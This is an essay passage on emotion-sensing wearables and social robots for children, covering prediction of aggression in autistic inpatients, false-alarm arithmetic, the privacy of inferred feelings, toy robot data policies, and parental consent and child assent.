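Some children cannot say how they feel. For them, researchers have tried to predict behaviour that adults can later observe, which gives a more reliable label than anyone's judgement of what the child feels. Matthew Goodwin's group at Northeastern University studied autistic young people admitted to psychiatric hospitals for dangerous behaviour. The patients wore an Empatica E4 wristband while staff logged each episode of aggression in an app synchronised with the wristband. The researchers later trained models to predict whether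 an episode would follow, using one to three minutes of pulse, skin conductance and movement data.

These studies report their results mainly as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment before an episode than to a randomly chosen other moment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Time-Series Prediction of Proximal Aggression Onset in Minimally-Verbal Youth* (Özdenizci, Cumpanasoiu and colleagues) covers 15 patients who spoke little or not at all. It reports an AUC of 0.69 for one model shared by all patients and an average of 0.80 for models fitted to each patient. In 2019, Goodwin and colleagues reached 0.71 and 0.84 respectively with 20 patients. *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023) covers 70 new patients, observed on four wards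 for 497 hours. It counts self-injury and meltdowns as well as aggression towards others, 6,665 episodes in all, and reports an AUC of 0.80 for predictions three minutes ahead. Pairs of observers agreed closely on the episodes, with kappas of 0.86 to 0.95.

"Three minutes ahead" means the model predicted whether an episode would start within the next three minutes, so a correct warning might give staff almost three minutes or only a few seconds.

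A more serious problem is that the best models also used the time since the patient's last episode, which staff had logged by hand. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, a review of 13 studies by Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026), compared the 2023 models on patients outside the training data. The AUC was 0.82 with the history of past episodes and 0.56 without it. Staff who have just seen an episode can already expect, without a wristband, that another may follow.

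The averages also hide large differences between patients. In the study by Özdenizci and colleagues, the personal models behind the average of 0.80 ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing*, published in September 2026, reports similar differences in detecting agitation. Clinicians briefly provoked mild agitation in 15 autistic young people aged 3 to 17, for example by taking away a favourite toy, and stopped at the first sign of it. The children wore movement sensors in a shirt and a microphone, and seven also wore a wrist or ankle sensor. The AUC was 0.72 when the agitation became visible and 0.61 half a minute earlier. It was above 0.9 for two children and below chance for one, who cried, kicked and threw things. For the seven children with a full set of signals from the wrist or ankle sensor, that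 sensor alone reached 0.56. When the team scored the same model with a random split of the recordings, the leaky method described earlier, the AUC rose to 0.99.

A ward cannot tell from these figures alone how many false alarms to expect. Imbiriba and colleagues left the trade-off between detecting episodes and raising false alarms to later work with clinicians and caregivers, and Romani and colleagues call for field trials to establish an acceptable rate of false alarms. A rough estimate is possible if the model's scores before episodes and at other times follow two bell curves of equal width. For the adults' heart recordings described earlier, this assumption predicts a false positive rate of 47 per cent at 80 per cent sensitivity, close to the 49 per cent the researchers measured.

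The Northeastern group considered 80 per cent sensitivity clinically valuable. If a model had to reach that sensitivity, its false positive rate would be 29 per cent with an AUC of 0.84 and 52 per cent with an AUC of 0.71. Northeastern University's *A Northeastern professor's algorithm can predict behavior in autistic children* reports a base rate on the ward of 548 episodes in 87 hours, or roughly one every ten minutes.

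Few places have so much aggression. In *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting*, Kartha, Anderson and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people aged 10 to 21 during 111 hours of special education lessons and counted about 100 acts of aggression, fewer than one an hour. The table assumes that a model makes one prediction a minute and that no two episodes start in the same minute.

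| | Ward, personal models (AUC 0.84) | Ward, shared model (AUC 0.71) | Classroom, AUC 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per hour | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Right alarms per hour | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| False alarms per hour | 15 | 28 | 17 |
| Precision | 25% | 15% | 4% |

The classroom study reported an AUC of 0.78 for predicting any "challenging behaviour" up to ten minutes ahead. The team also counted more than 1,200 episodes of repetitive movement and about 700 of self-injury as challenging behaviours, so only about one event in twenty was aggression. A teacher who received a correct alarm would most often see a student rocking or flapping his hands, which may need no response.

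Staff can check a prediction of aggression a few minutes later, but they lose this advantage once they start acting on the alarms. If a nurse responds by moving a boy to a quieter room and nothing happens, staff cannot tell from the log whether she prevented an episode or none was coming. The researchers in Boston could count errors because nobody on the wards was acting on the predictions. To learn whether live alarms are right, a hospital would have to compare periods when staff receive them with similar periods when they do not.

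### How likely is likely enough

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on if acting is cheap and a missed case is costly. Let p be the probability that the state is present, given the flag. If the state is present, acting brings a benefit B, and if it is absent, acting costs C, both compared with leaving the child alone. The expected gain from acting is then

p × B − (1 − p) × C

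This is above zero when p × (B + C) is greater than C, which gives the threshold:

act if p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alarm does good, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent chance that the alarm is correct. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if the good is nine times the harm.

Suppose a distress detector has the same 24 per cent precision as the Cambridge model. An unneeded offer of a break does little harm. If a needed break does five times as much good as an unneeded offer does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or 17 per cent, and the robot should make the offer. At 24 per cent precision, the benefit has to be a little more than three times the harm, which is plausible for the first offer of the day. By the fourth offer, three have probably been unneeded, and the girl who is close to beating her record may well have stopped listening, so the harm (C)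 has gone up and the benefit (B) has gone down.

Ward staff apply the same rule informally. They told Özdenizci and colleagues that avoiding a dangerous episode probably outweighs the harm of a false positive. That is a reasonable judgement about one alarm. But under the estimates in the table, the benefit of avoiding an episode would have to be more than three times the harm of a false alarm with personal models, nearly six times with the shared model, and 23 times in the classroom. This would also have to hold at fifteen or more false alarms an hour, each of which takes a nurse away from somebody else.

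Some systems skip the calculation and trigger an alarm at a fixed reading. In *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy*, a randomised trial, a parent's phone warned of an impending tantrum when the child's heart rate averaged 105 to 129 beats per minute over ten minutes. Much of that range is normal for a child aged five to seven, and the parent has no way to know p. The team that studied agitation argues for a separate threshold for each child, partly because their model gave high scores to one child's calm periods.

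A referral to child protection is a harder case. A false one can lead to interviews and a lasting record, and can teach the child not to talk to adults. If B and C were equal, 24 per cent would fall far short of the threshold. But B is arguably much larger, because getting a child out of danger does far more good than a false referral does harm. Suppose a true referral has a benefit of 100 and a false one a harm of 20. The threshold is then 17 per cent, and a referral seems justified under the rule even though the flag is wrong three times out of four.

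It is a mistake to compare an immediate referral only with doing nothing, because an adult could talk to the child first. Suppose an immediate referral gains 100 if the child is in danger and loses 20 if she is not. Talking first gains 90 if she is in danger, because a referral still follows a little later, and loses 1 if she is not. At a 24 per cent probability of danger, the expected gain is 0.24 × 100 − 0.76 × 20, or about 9, for an immediate referral and 0.24 × 90 − 0.76 × 1, or about 21, for talking first. Skipping the conversation gains an extra 10 if she is in danger and loses an extra 19 if she is not, so an immediate referral is better only when the probability of danger is above 19 ÷ 29, or 66 per cent. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever a conversation and a short delay both do little harm. If delay could be fatal, or if talking to the child might alert the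 person who is hurting her, the case for referring at once is stronger.

The 24 per cent is also the probability that a psychologist would have marked the same item in a story about a rabbit or a tiger, not the probability that a child is in danger. Most children with such a mark need no protection, so the p in the referral rule should be much lower, and it cannot be estimated from the Cambridge counts.

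## Privacy of inferred feelings

When the hospital robot flags the girl as distressed, something may have gone wrong even if the nurse never opens the file and nobody acts on it. The robot has still drawn a conclusion about feelings she had not chosen to share.

"Privacy" can refer here to the recording (such as video of a child's frown or a trace of her pulse), to the inference that she is distressed, or to the sharing of that inference with a nurse, a parent, a company or her next school. A robot can film a child without running any emotion software. It can also score each video frame for emotion and discard the frame at once, so a company that promises to delete all video may still keep the scores. A therapist may have good reason to record a session and to conclude that a boy was anxious, but still wrong him by telling his football coach.

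### Inference as a separate intrusion

People have an interest in deciding who knows what they feel. The philosopher Andrei Marmor holds that privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves, including the ability to show different sides of ourselves to different people. A girl who is afraid of a needle might tell her mother but put on a brave face for the nurse. If software infers her fear from a wristband that measures her pulse, she loses that choice, even if she agreed to wear it and everyone could see her face. Permission to record her doesn't cover the inference, which needs its own justification.

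Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, build on Marmor's account and begin with Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote them. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, the charity took Radar offline permanently, nine days after its launch.

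Samaritans' position resembles one the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended in 1975. She held that people who make something public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. By the same logic, they also waive it over whatever others can deduce from it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. In their example, an actress posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. He wrongs her, because she did not choose to publish the diagnosis. A child who lets a robot see her face is in a similar position, and probably understands even less of what she is revealing.

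Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. If Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, Tom may conclude that Smith's kidneys don't work, even if Smith didn't realise this would follow. Mainz's reasoning is that no step along the way violated Smith's privacy, so the result doesn't either. He thinks the same holds when a computer makes the inference, for example by predicting a man's vote from the pickup truck he likes to talk about.

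He also argues that the rival view has absurd consequences. On that view, someone who knew he couldn't help guessing his neighbour's politics from the neighbour's truck would have a duty to look away when the neighbour drove home.

That would be absurd, but the example depends on a person who can't help drawing the conclusion. A robot's designer can leave out the classifier that would draw it. Mainz also limits his principle to information obtained legitimately. He allows that Tom might be deceiving Smith if he asked about the dialysis to learn something Smith didn't know he was revealing. A robot comes close to this if it proposes a memory game partly to measure how a child copes with losing and nobody tells her.

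The main disagreement is over whether people can give up a right without meaning to. Mainz thinks they sometimes can, and that some people should have been more careful about what they communicated. That argument is reasonable for an adult who posts online, but weak for a nine-year-old who doesn't know what skin conductance reveals and couldn't control her sweating if she did. The case for treating inference as a separate intrusion is therefore strong for children. The intrusion might still be justified, for example when a child is in pain and cannot speak.

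### Parents and teachers read faces all day

Nobody asks a mother to justify noticing that her daughter is worried, so it may seem odd to ask this of a robot. Rumbold and Wilson accept that people cannot help making many such inferences, and that nobody has a duty to avoid the unavoidable. But someone who overhears the neighbours quarrelling through an open window still has a duty not to listen closely or repeat what they said. A mother also has a good reason to watch her child closely because she is responsible for her, and a robot that works for the mother might share some of that justification.

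Critics of emotion-sensing robots usually argue that machines, unlike parents and teachers, keep permanent records of the feelings they infer, operate at large scale, send their inferences to unseen recipients, and produce numbers that people treat as authoritative. Some of these arguments are more convincing than others.

A robot's score of a child's emotions can last for years, whereas a teacher may forget within days that a boy sulked. In *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (McStay and Rosner, 2021), Josh Golin, who campaigned against marketing to children, worried that a profile might label a child "prone to tantrums". The paediatrician Jenny Radesky thought that keeping emotion data for a long time could harm a child's growth and sense of who she is. But teachers write reports too, and a robot could discard its scores after each session. The permanence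 of scores is a reason not to store them, but it has little bearing on whether a robot should infer feelings.

Records of inferred emotions take up little storage. A robot that scores seven emotions once a second during half an hour of daily play produces 12,600 numbers a day. At four bytes each, a year of scores takes up about 18 megabytes, less than a minute of ordinary phone video. A teacher with 25 pupils catches only glimpses of each one, so a child can expect most of her passing moods to go unnoticed. Constant measurement removes that privacy, although the parent of one small child may watch almost as closely.

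The point about unseen recipients is harder to answer. The girl usually knows when her mother is looking at her and can turn away or explain herself, but she cannot know who will read a score stored on a company's server in ten years. Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute told McStay and Rosner that he feared such records would reach universities, healthcare providers and employers. Ben Bland of the emotion analytics company Sensum expected data on negative emotions to be the most commercially valuable, because people spend more when depressed.

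People also give numbers more authority than impressions. If a teacher says a girl "seemed upset", a colleague may ask why the teacher thinks so, whereas "distressed: 0.8" looks like a measurement. In Picard's story of Jodie, for example, a friend trusted a wristband trace over Jodie's own account of what calmed her. But researchers can test a score against evidence, and hardly anyone tests a teacher's hunches. A score that had passed good tests might deserve more weight than a hunch, but few of the detectors described so far have come close to passing such tests.

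A robot that told the child its guess, let her correct it and then erased it would avoid most of these problems.

### Wrong inferences

Many inferences about feelings are wrong, and it is unclear whether a robot that labels a calm child "anxious" has breached her privacy. Mainz finds it strange to think that a false belief about someone could breach that person's privacy. On one common account, a person has privacy about a fact as long as others don't know it, and nobody can know something false.

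Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, works with this account but separates privacy from the right to privacy. In his example, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. She has learned nothing about Linda, yet she seems to have violated Linda's right to privacy. Munch explains this by arguing that violations of the right are forms of inquiry, meaning steps towards answering a question about someone. This would also explain why a man who hides a camera in somebody's house violates the right even if he never watches the footage.

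This fits the earlier example of the school detector, where most of the flags were wrong. If only true conclusions could intrude, the false flags would not be intrusions, and a less accurate detector would intrude less. The detector examined all the children in the same way, so it makes more sense to say that it intruded on all of them. But Munch offers inquiry only as a necessary condition. A nurse who asks "Are you scared?" is also inquiring, and does nothing wrong.

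A false label also interferes with how a child presents herself, which is the interest Marmor thinks privacy protects. To correct the label "anxious", the girl may have to reveal a feeling she was keeping to herself, perhaps boredom or embarrassment. Young children can rarely switch off emotion detection or reject the limited list of emotions it offers, though adults can, as Jag Minhas of the emotion analytics company Sensing-Feeling pointed out to McStay and Rosner.

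### The score "anxious" in three rooms

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is more useful for judging which inquiries are acceptable, a question Munch's account leaves open. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, holds that gathering and sharing information must follow the norms of the setting. Her theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality). Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms, but not the patient's name, with other doctors to help with a diagnosis.

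The table applies the theory to one child and one score, "anxious".

| | Therapy room | Classroom | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | the therapist's robot | the school's robot | a toy robot |
| Expected recipient | the therapist | the teacher | whoever the child decides to tell |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | to help her that day | her own choice |
| Example of a breach | the therapist sends it to her school | it appears on a screen in front of classmates, or goes into a permanent file | it goes to the manufacturer, or to a parent's phone without her knowledge |

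Therapy is the easiest case, because the family came for help with the child's feelings and reading them is part of the therapist's job. If the therapist wants a colleague's opinion, the doctor's rule applies and the therapist can leave out the child's name.

Pupils expect a teacher to notice if they are upset, but not to have a reading of their emotions for every minute of the lesson. Even if only the teacher sees these readings, the information has changed from an occasional impression to a continuous record.

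Privacy in the bedroom depends most on the child's age. Parents commonly use a monitor to listen to a baby, and few people object. An alert on a father's phone that his thirteen-year-old was "anxious" at 9.40 p.m. is different, because at that age a closed door normally means that he should knock and ask.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply to raw signals. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, asks whether the norms for low-level data are enough to cover the higher-level data inferred from it. She thinks the theory can handle this, but sees a greater challenge in data such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning and so escape the norms. Skin conductance readings pose a similar problem. Few parents have any expectations about them, though they would have some about their child being labelled "anxious". A researcher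 who asks parents only whether they mind the wristband will miss their objections to what is inferred from it.

Contextual integrity has become perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique. The theory relies on existing norms, which can change. If toys that infer feelings become common, people may come to expect them in bedrooms, and the theory will offer fewer grounds for objecting to them. A defender could answer that a bedroom gives a child somewhere to be upset without being watched, and that this matters whatever other families do.

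Expectations may already be changing. Nearly half of American parents of young children have bought or considered buying an AI toy, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026). The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports a British Standards Institution poll in which 50 per cent of children aged 16 and under had received an AI toy or learning device, defined broadly to include smart tablets.

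### What home robots collect

Miko sells small talking robots for children. In its *Privacy policy* (2026) for the Miko 3 and Miko Mini, the company reserves the right to collect a user's "face, voice and emotional states" so that users can log in securely and have a better experience. It doesn't specify which emotions it means or which signals it would infer them from. The phrase appears in a passage on biometric data. The company promises not to sell this data or use it for advertising, and to destroy it within three years of last use.

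A separate schedule sets out how long Miko keeps each kind of children's data, such as photos, game scores and transcripts, but has no entry for emotional states. Parents therefore cannot tell which rule would apply to a score such as "sad". The general rule is also unclear. In one place, Miko promises to delete a child's profile 24 months after the account becomes inactive, and defines "inactive" as 24 months without use, so deletion comes after four years without use. Elsewhere, deletion seems to come after only 24 months without use.

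The company's other material adds to the confusion. Its brochure for the Miko 3 lists emotion as part of the robot's face analysis. On its safety page, Miko promises "No facial recognition data stored", but in the policy it says it will "store and recognize your child's unique face and voice data". The last two statements are compatible if the face data stays on the robot, as the retention schedule indicates, but a parent who read only the safety page would wrongly think that no face data is stored at all.

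In February 2026 the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026) released a letter to Miko from the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. Their staff had examined the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies to children since December 2025, amounting to thousands and possibly tens of thousands of files. The files contained only the robot's side of each conversation, but a reply such as "I'm sorry you felt lonely at school" would reveal both a feeling and where it arose. The senators also asked what "emotional states" meant in Miko's policy and why the company kept biometric data for three years. Miko updated the policy seven weeks later, but it still contains both provisions, with no explanation of either.

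Embodied's *Children's Privacy Statement* (2021) says that the American company's robot, Moxie, processed video itself, turned it into "Facial Expression Datapoints" and then deleted it. The datapoints went to cloud storage for up to 18 months, and Embodied used them to analyse the child's expressions and emotions. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* also notes that recordings and images stay on the robot, while data from them leave it. Embodied said it could not link the datapoints to a particular child, because the robot stored them under an encrypted identifier. Parents needed the company's app or a recovery key to see or delete the datapoints.

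Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing, a possibility its children's privacy statement had not covered. Under the 18-month retention limit, data from the robot's last weeks could have been kept until the middle of 2026, and a parent without the recovery key would have depended on the app still working. Miko, by contrast, warns that it may sell or transfer customers' information in a merger or bankruptcy, as far as law and contracts permit. A company the parents had never heard of could then acquire a record of their child's moods, which in Nissenbaum's terms would change the recipient but nothing else about the flow.

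Parents already worry about who will have data on their children's emotions. McStay and Rosner surveyed 1,000 British parents in February 2020. Forty-eight per cent were uncomfortable with internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions, and 30 per cent were comfortable. Asked about a wearable device that would report a child's emotions to them, 80 per cent said they would be concerned about who had access to the data, and 59 per cent found the device intrusive. But 43 per cent thought it would help with their parenting, and 42 per cent didn't know what they would do with the information. The survey included no explanation of how well such devices work, so some interested parents probably assumed that the devices work well. In December 2025, more than eight in ten of 1,004 American parents were concerned about AI toys collecting their children's personal information, according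 to SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*.

### Siblings and other bystanders

A robot in a family home can also record people who never agreed to use it. Miko warns that its robot may capture the voices of people nearby, and that it keeps recording for ten seconds after the user stops talking. The company makes the owner responsible for complying with the law, which may mean telling visitors that the robot can detect their faces and voices and getting their consent. If a child's friend comes to play, the owner would have to explain this to the friend's parents, which few owners will do. Embodied likewise said that Moxie might record anyone within range.

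Emotion software can also attribute a feeling to the wrong person. If a girl's little brother cries in the background, the system may record her as sad. A robot could avoid this by analysing only the enrolled child's face, but it would then have to examine every visitor's face at least once to check that it isn't the child's. Moxie did something like this, and could ask a stranger "who are you".

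A child's score can also reveal information about other people. If a girl's readings show "anxious" on most evenings when her father comes home, they are also a record about him, whether or not it is fair. Arriaga, Neto and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethical Considerations in Designing and Testing Robots for Children in Educational Settings* that robots in schools raise privacy issues for teachers and parents as well as children. A head teacher could easily treat a class's average boredom score as an assessment of its teacher.

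### What technical protections leave exposed

Processing everything on the robot keeps video and voice off the company's servers, where they could be leaked or transferred in a bankruptcy. The Cambridge group ran a small model on the university's own computers for a similar reason, and got weak results. Local processing does not keep the inference itself private. A parent who opens the app still sees "anxious", and a thief or second-hand buyer may find whatever the robot has stored.

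Discarding video after computing the features, as Moxie did, keeps a child's appearance private but leaves the data about her expressions. It also removes the evidence needed to check that data. If the software scored a frown of concentration as anger, nobody can replay the video and see that she was working on a puzzle.

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A server sends the model to many devices, and each device trains it on its own user's data and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes and repeats the process. Luján-Mora (2025) reports such a system for detecting students' emotions on their own phones, tablets and laptops through Moodle, an online learning platform. It reached a precision of 87 per cent and a sensitivity of 85 per cent, but these figures do not measure how well it protects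 privacy.

The changes to the weights can themselves reveal the data. Suppose a very simple model predicts stress by multiplying two features by their weights and adding a constant. One device trains on a single moment, in which a girl's pulse is 16 beats above her usual rate and her brows are 3 millimetres lower. The model predicts 0.3 and the label is 1, for "stressed", so the error is −0.7. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the error times the feature, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone:

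pulse weight: −0.7 × 16 = −11.2

brow weight: −0.7 × 3 = −2.1

constant: −0.7

Dividing −11.2 and −2.1 by −0.7 gives 16 and 3. The server also knows the model, so it can work out that the prediction was 0.3 and the label 1. It has now recovered the girl's features and learned that somebody labelled her stressed, although her device sent neither. Real models have far more weights and train on many moments at once, which makes recovery harder but not always impossible. Engineers can encrypt the changes so that the server sees only their total, or they can add random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. These protections do not limit who sees the score when the finished model runs.

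Deletion is the last step, and it depends on the company carrying it out. Miko promises to delete a child's information within 45 days of a parent's verified request, and gives 90 days as an example of how often it overwrites its backups. It may sometimes remove identifying details instead of deleting the data. Deleting a score does not undo a decision a teacher has already made because of it.

A company that erased the label "anxious" but kept the transcripts could make the same inference the next day. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* argues that rights to access, correct and delete data work poorly when the concern is a model's ability to produce sensitive inferences.

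The most direct protection is not to run the emotion software. On the Miko robot, parents can cover the camera or disable it in the app, which stops the robot from reading the child's face, but it still needs the child's voice to hold a conversation.

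## Consent and assent

Consent is valid only if the person giving it has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and can withdraw consent later. Parents who leave a robot's camera uncovered may not have agreed to everything its software does with the images.

Suppose the mother of the girl in the memory game signs a form that mentions a camera and a wristband, while her daughter, who will wear the wristband, signs nothing. If the form doesn't say that software will infer stress, the mother lacks information. If it does, but she assumes the software can tell stress from excitement, she hasn't understood what she is agreeing to. Her choice isn't free if the clinic accepts only children who use the robot. The right to withdraw is of little use once other people have read the score.

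### Permission, assent and dissent

A parent's permission is the legal agreement that lets a child take part. Assent is the child's own agreement, and dissent is the child's refusal, whether in words or by turning away from the robot. A child who sits still may be neither assenting nor dissenting.

*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for researchers who interview pupils, explains that minors in the United States can only assent. Arriaga and colleagues describe a more flexible rule in the UK, where children under 16 usually need a parent's consent but may be able to consent themselves if they are mature enough to understand the research. Lawyers call such children "Gillick competent", after a 1985 court case about contraceptive advice.

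A child's capacity to assent depends on what she is asked as well as on her age. By about four, children understand that two people can know different things, so a four-year-old can expect a robot not to know what she has hidden in a box. To assent to emotion sensing, she would have to grasp the stranger idea that the robot may infer things from her sweat that she never told it. Arriaga and colleagues report European guidance that information for children under five should consist mainly of pictures, and they consider interviews and surveys generally suitable from about seven. Age is only a rough guide, though. About one child in fourteen starts school with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in understanding or using speech, and may struggle at ten with an explanation that a classmate followed at seven.

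A six-year-old can decide whether she wants to play with a robot this afternoon, but not whether a company should keep her stress scores for three years. It seems sensible for parents to decide about consequences the child cannot foresee, and for a session to go ahead only if parent and child both agree. Her refusal should then end any session held for research or fun. A child who needs a hearing test may have to take it despite her protests, but she can still refuse the robot's emotion software, because her need justifies only the test.

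### Rules on a parent's permission

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) applies to commercial online services aimed at children under 13, including robots that connect to the internet. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, and must ask again before materially changing how it uses that information. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise someone, such as faceprints, voiceprints and gait patterns. Parents can agree to data collection but refuse disclosure to third parties, unless disclosure is integral to the service.

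An emotion score such as "sad: 0.8" doesn't identify anyone by itself, so it fits awkwardly into COPPA's definition of personal information. The Commission had proposed adding data derived from a child's face, voice or gait to the definition, but dropped that language. A score still counts as personal information if a company collects it from the child online and stores it with her name or account. A score that the robot computes and erases without sending it anywhere probably falls outside the rule. COPPA gives the child no say, and it stops protecting her when she turns 13.

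Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. When an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16, though member states can lower this age to as little as 13. Companies must explain their use of data in language a child can easily understand, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. A state school that wants to use an emotion-sensing robot may therefore need a legal ground other than parental consent.

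### Agreeing to inferences nobody has thought of

A consent form cannot list inferences that nobody has thought of yet. For the Cambridge recordings, guardians consented to sessions with NAO in which a psychologist assessed the children's stories. The group published its first results in 2022. Three years later, Abbasi and colleagues ran the stories through a vision-language model that did not exist when the children told them, so the guardians could not have considered that model when they consented.

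The team ran the model on the university's own computers to control where the children's words went, and it withheld the raw transcripts from other researchers because none of the interviewees had agreed to sharing. In effect, it treated the guardians' original consent as enough for a new analysis, but required separate agreement for sharing.

There is a reasonable case for this. The model applied the same test manual to the same stories, and the study aimed to compare it with the psychologist, not to make decisions about the children. A guardian who had accepted the psychologist's assessment would probably have accepted the experiment. But if inference is a separate intrusion, the new analysis matters as well as the sharing, because it can produce new information about a child, not just give more people access to what is already known. If the next model could detect a developmental disorder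 from the same stories, the guardians' agreement to a well-being study would be a weak basis for running it.

People can agree to some things they cannot foresee in detail. A patient can reasonably let a surgeon deal with whatever the operation reveals because the surgeon's purpose is fixed. A consent form could also fix the purpose, who has access and what they may do with the results, while leaving the method open. "We may use new software to study how children talk about feelings, and nobody will use the results to make decisions about your child" would have covered the Cambridge study. "We may analyse the recordings for research" is too vague because it would also cover an attempt to build a lie detector. The GDPR's preamble similarly accepts consent to certain areas of research when scientists cannot fully specify the purpose in advance.

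Consent given on a child's behalf also becomes out of date. Arriaga and colleagues advise researchers running long studies to keep giving children age-appropriate information and to check that they still agree to the use of their data. A girl recorded at nine might decide at sixteen that nobody should run new software on what she told a robot. Contacting families again is expensive, and researchers will lose touch with some of them, but the expense seems justified at least when someone might act on an individual child's result.

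### The robot as a confidant

A child may have all the information about a robot and still misunderstand what it is. MIT Media Lab's *kids relationships and learning with social robots* describes children hugging a robot, telling it stories and treating it as something like a friend. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), children aged 6 to 11 treated AI toys as social actors but challenged them when the toys behaved inconsistently. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which discusses using the NAO robot with an autistic child, warns that children may not understand that a robot is revealing their secrets to other people.

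Researchers at Mississippi State University have tested whether children confide more in robots than in people. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus et al., 2019) analysed 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17, 75 conducted by robots and 67 by young adults. Afterwards, the children attributed significantly more "socially protective factors" to the robots than to the adults. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) reports that more than half of the children in the group's research felt able to tell the robot things they could not tell a person.

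Children's disclosures to robot and human interviewers differed much less. Bethel et al. (2016), in *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying*, compared the two with 60 children aged 8 to 12 and found few significant differences. Children were more likely to tell the robot that classmates were teased about their looks, but a study that compares many answers will sometimes find such a difference by chance. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Mental Wellbeing of Children via Human-Robot Interaction*, write that children are more likely to disclose confidential information to robots than to adults, but note that the bullying study found a difference on only one point. The evidence that children feel safer with robots is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disclose more to them.

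That feeling of safety is a problem for consent if it rests on a mistake. In the bullying interviews, two researchers in another room chose what the robot said and typed in details of what the child said, while three cameras and three microphones recorded. The researchers had told the children about the recording, and parent and child had signed forms. But a child who thought a robot would be less likely than an adult to pass things on was wrong, because adults were listening.

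The risk is greater when the robot also infers what a child has not said. *Draw My Life*, a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, aims to build a robot that encourages children to open up and uses its sensors to detect possible bullying. This might help children who would otherwise keep quiet. But a child who chose their words carefully might still reveal through their face and voice what they had decided to hold back.

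In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, Leite and Lehman tested how children react when a robot reveals something it has sensed without their knowledge. Each of 28 children aged 4 to 10 privately put two of five story characters into a treasure chest and closed it. Radio tags in the characters identified the missing pair. The robot then told half the children a story about the two characters in the chest, and most of these children immediately checked that the chest was closed. Parents rated the reactions of children aged seven and over at 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), compared with 4.6 in the comparison group. The difference was negligible among younger children.

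The children's answers to the robot are just as relevant to assent. When it asked what they thought of its story, every child said it was good. On paper afterwards, the children whose secret it had revealed rated its storytelling 4.3 out of 5, while the others rated it 4.9. When asked about the disclosure, most could not remember or explain it. If children are this polite to a robot, it should not be the one to ask whether they mind being sensed. A child could instead circle a face on a sheet of paper, one of the methods Arriaga and colleagues mention.

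Adults can correct some of a child's misunderstanding about who will hear what she tells a robot. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues, 2026), fourteen parents and professionals discussed robots for children with language disorder and children who had fled their countries. They expected children to trust a robot very quickly, and wanted adults to tell the children that other people would see what they said and that someone would act on serious concerns. The adult could then ask the child to explain in her own words who will hear what she tells the robot. She might then say less, but what she did say would be better evidence of what she was willing to share.

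Researchers do not always need to hide a robot's human operator. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* (Björling, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), 62 American teenagers took turns operating a robot, talking to it about stress, and watching. The teenagers engaged emotionally even though everyone knew that a classmate was controlling the robot. Younger children might respond differently, and people may tell a robot less when a classmate is controlling it.

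### Room to refuse

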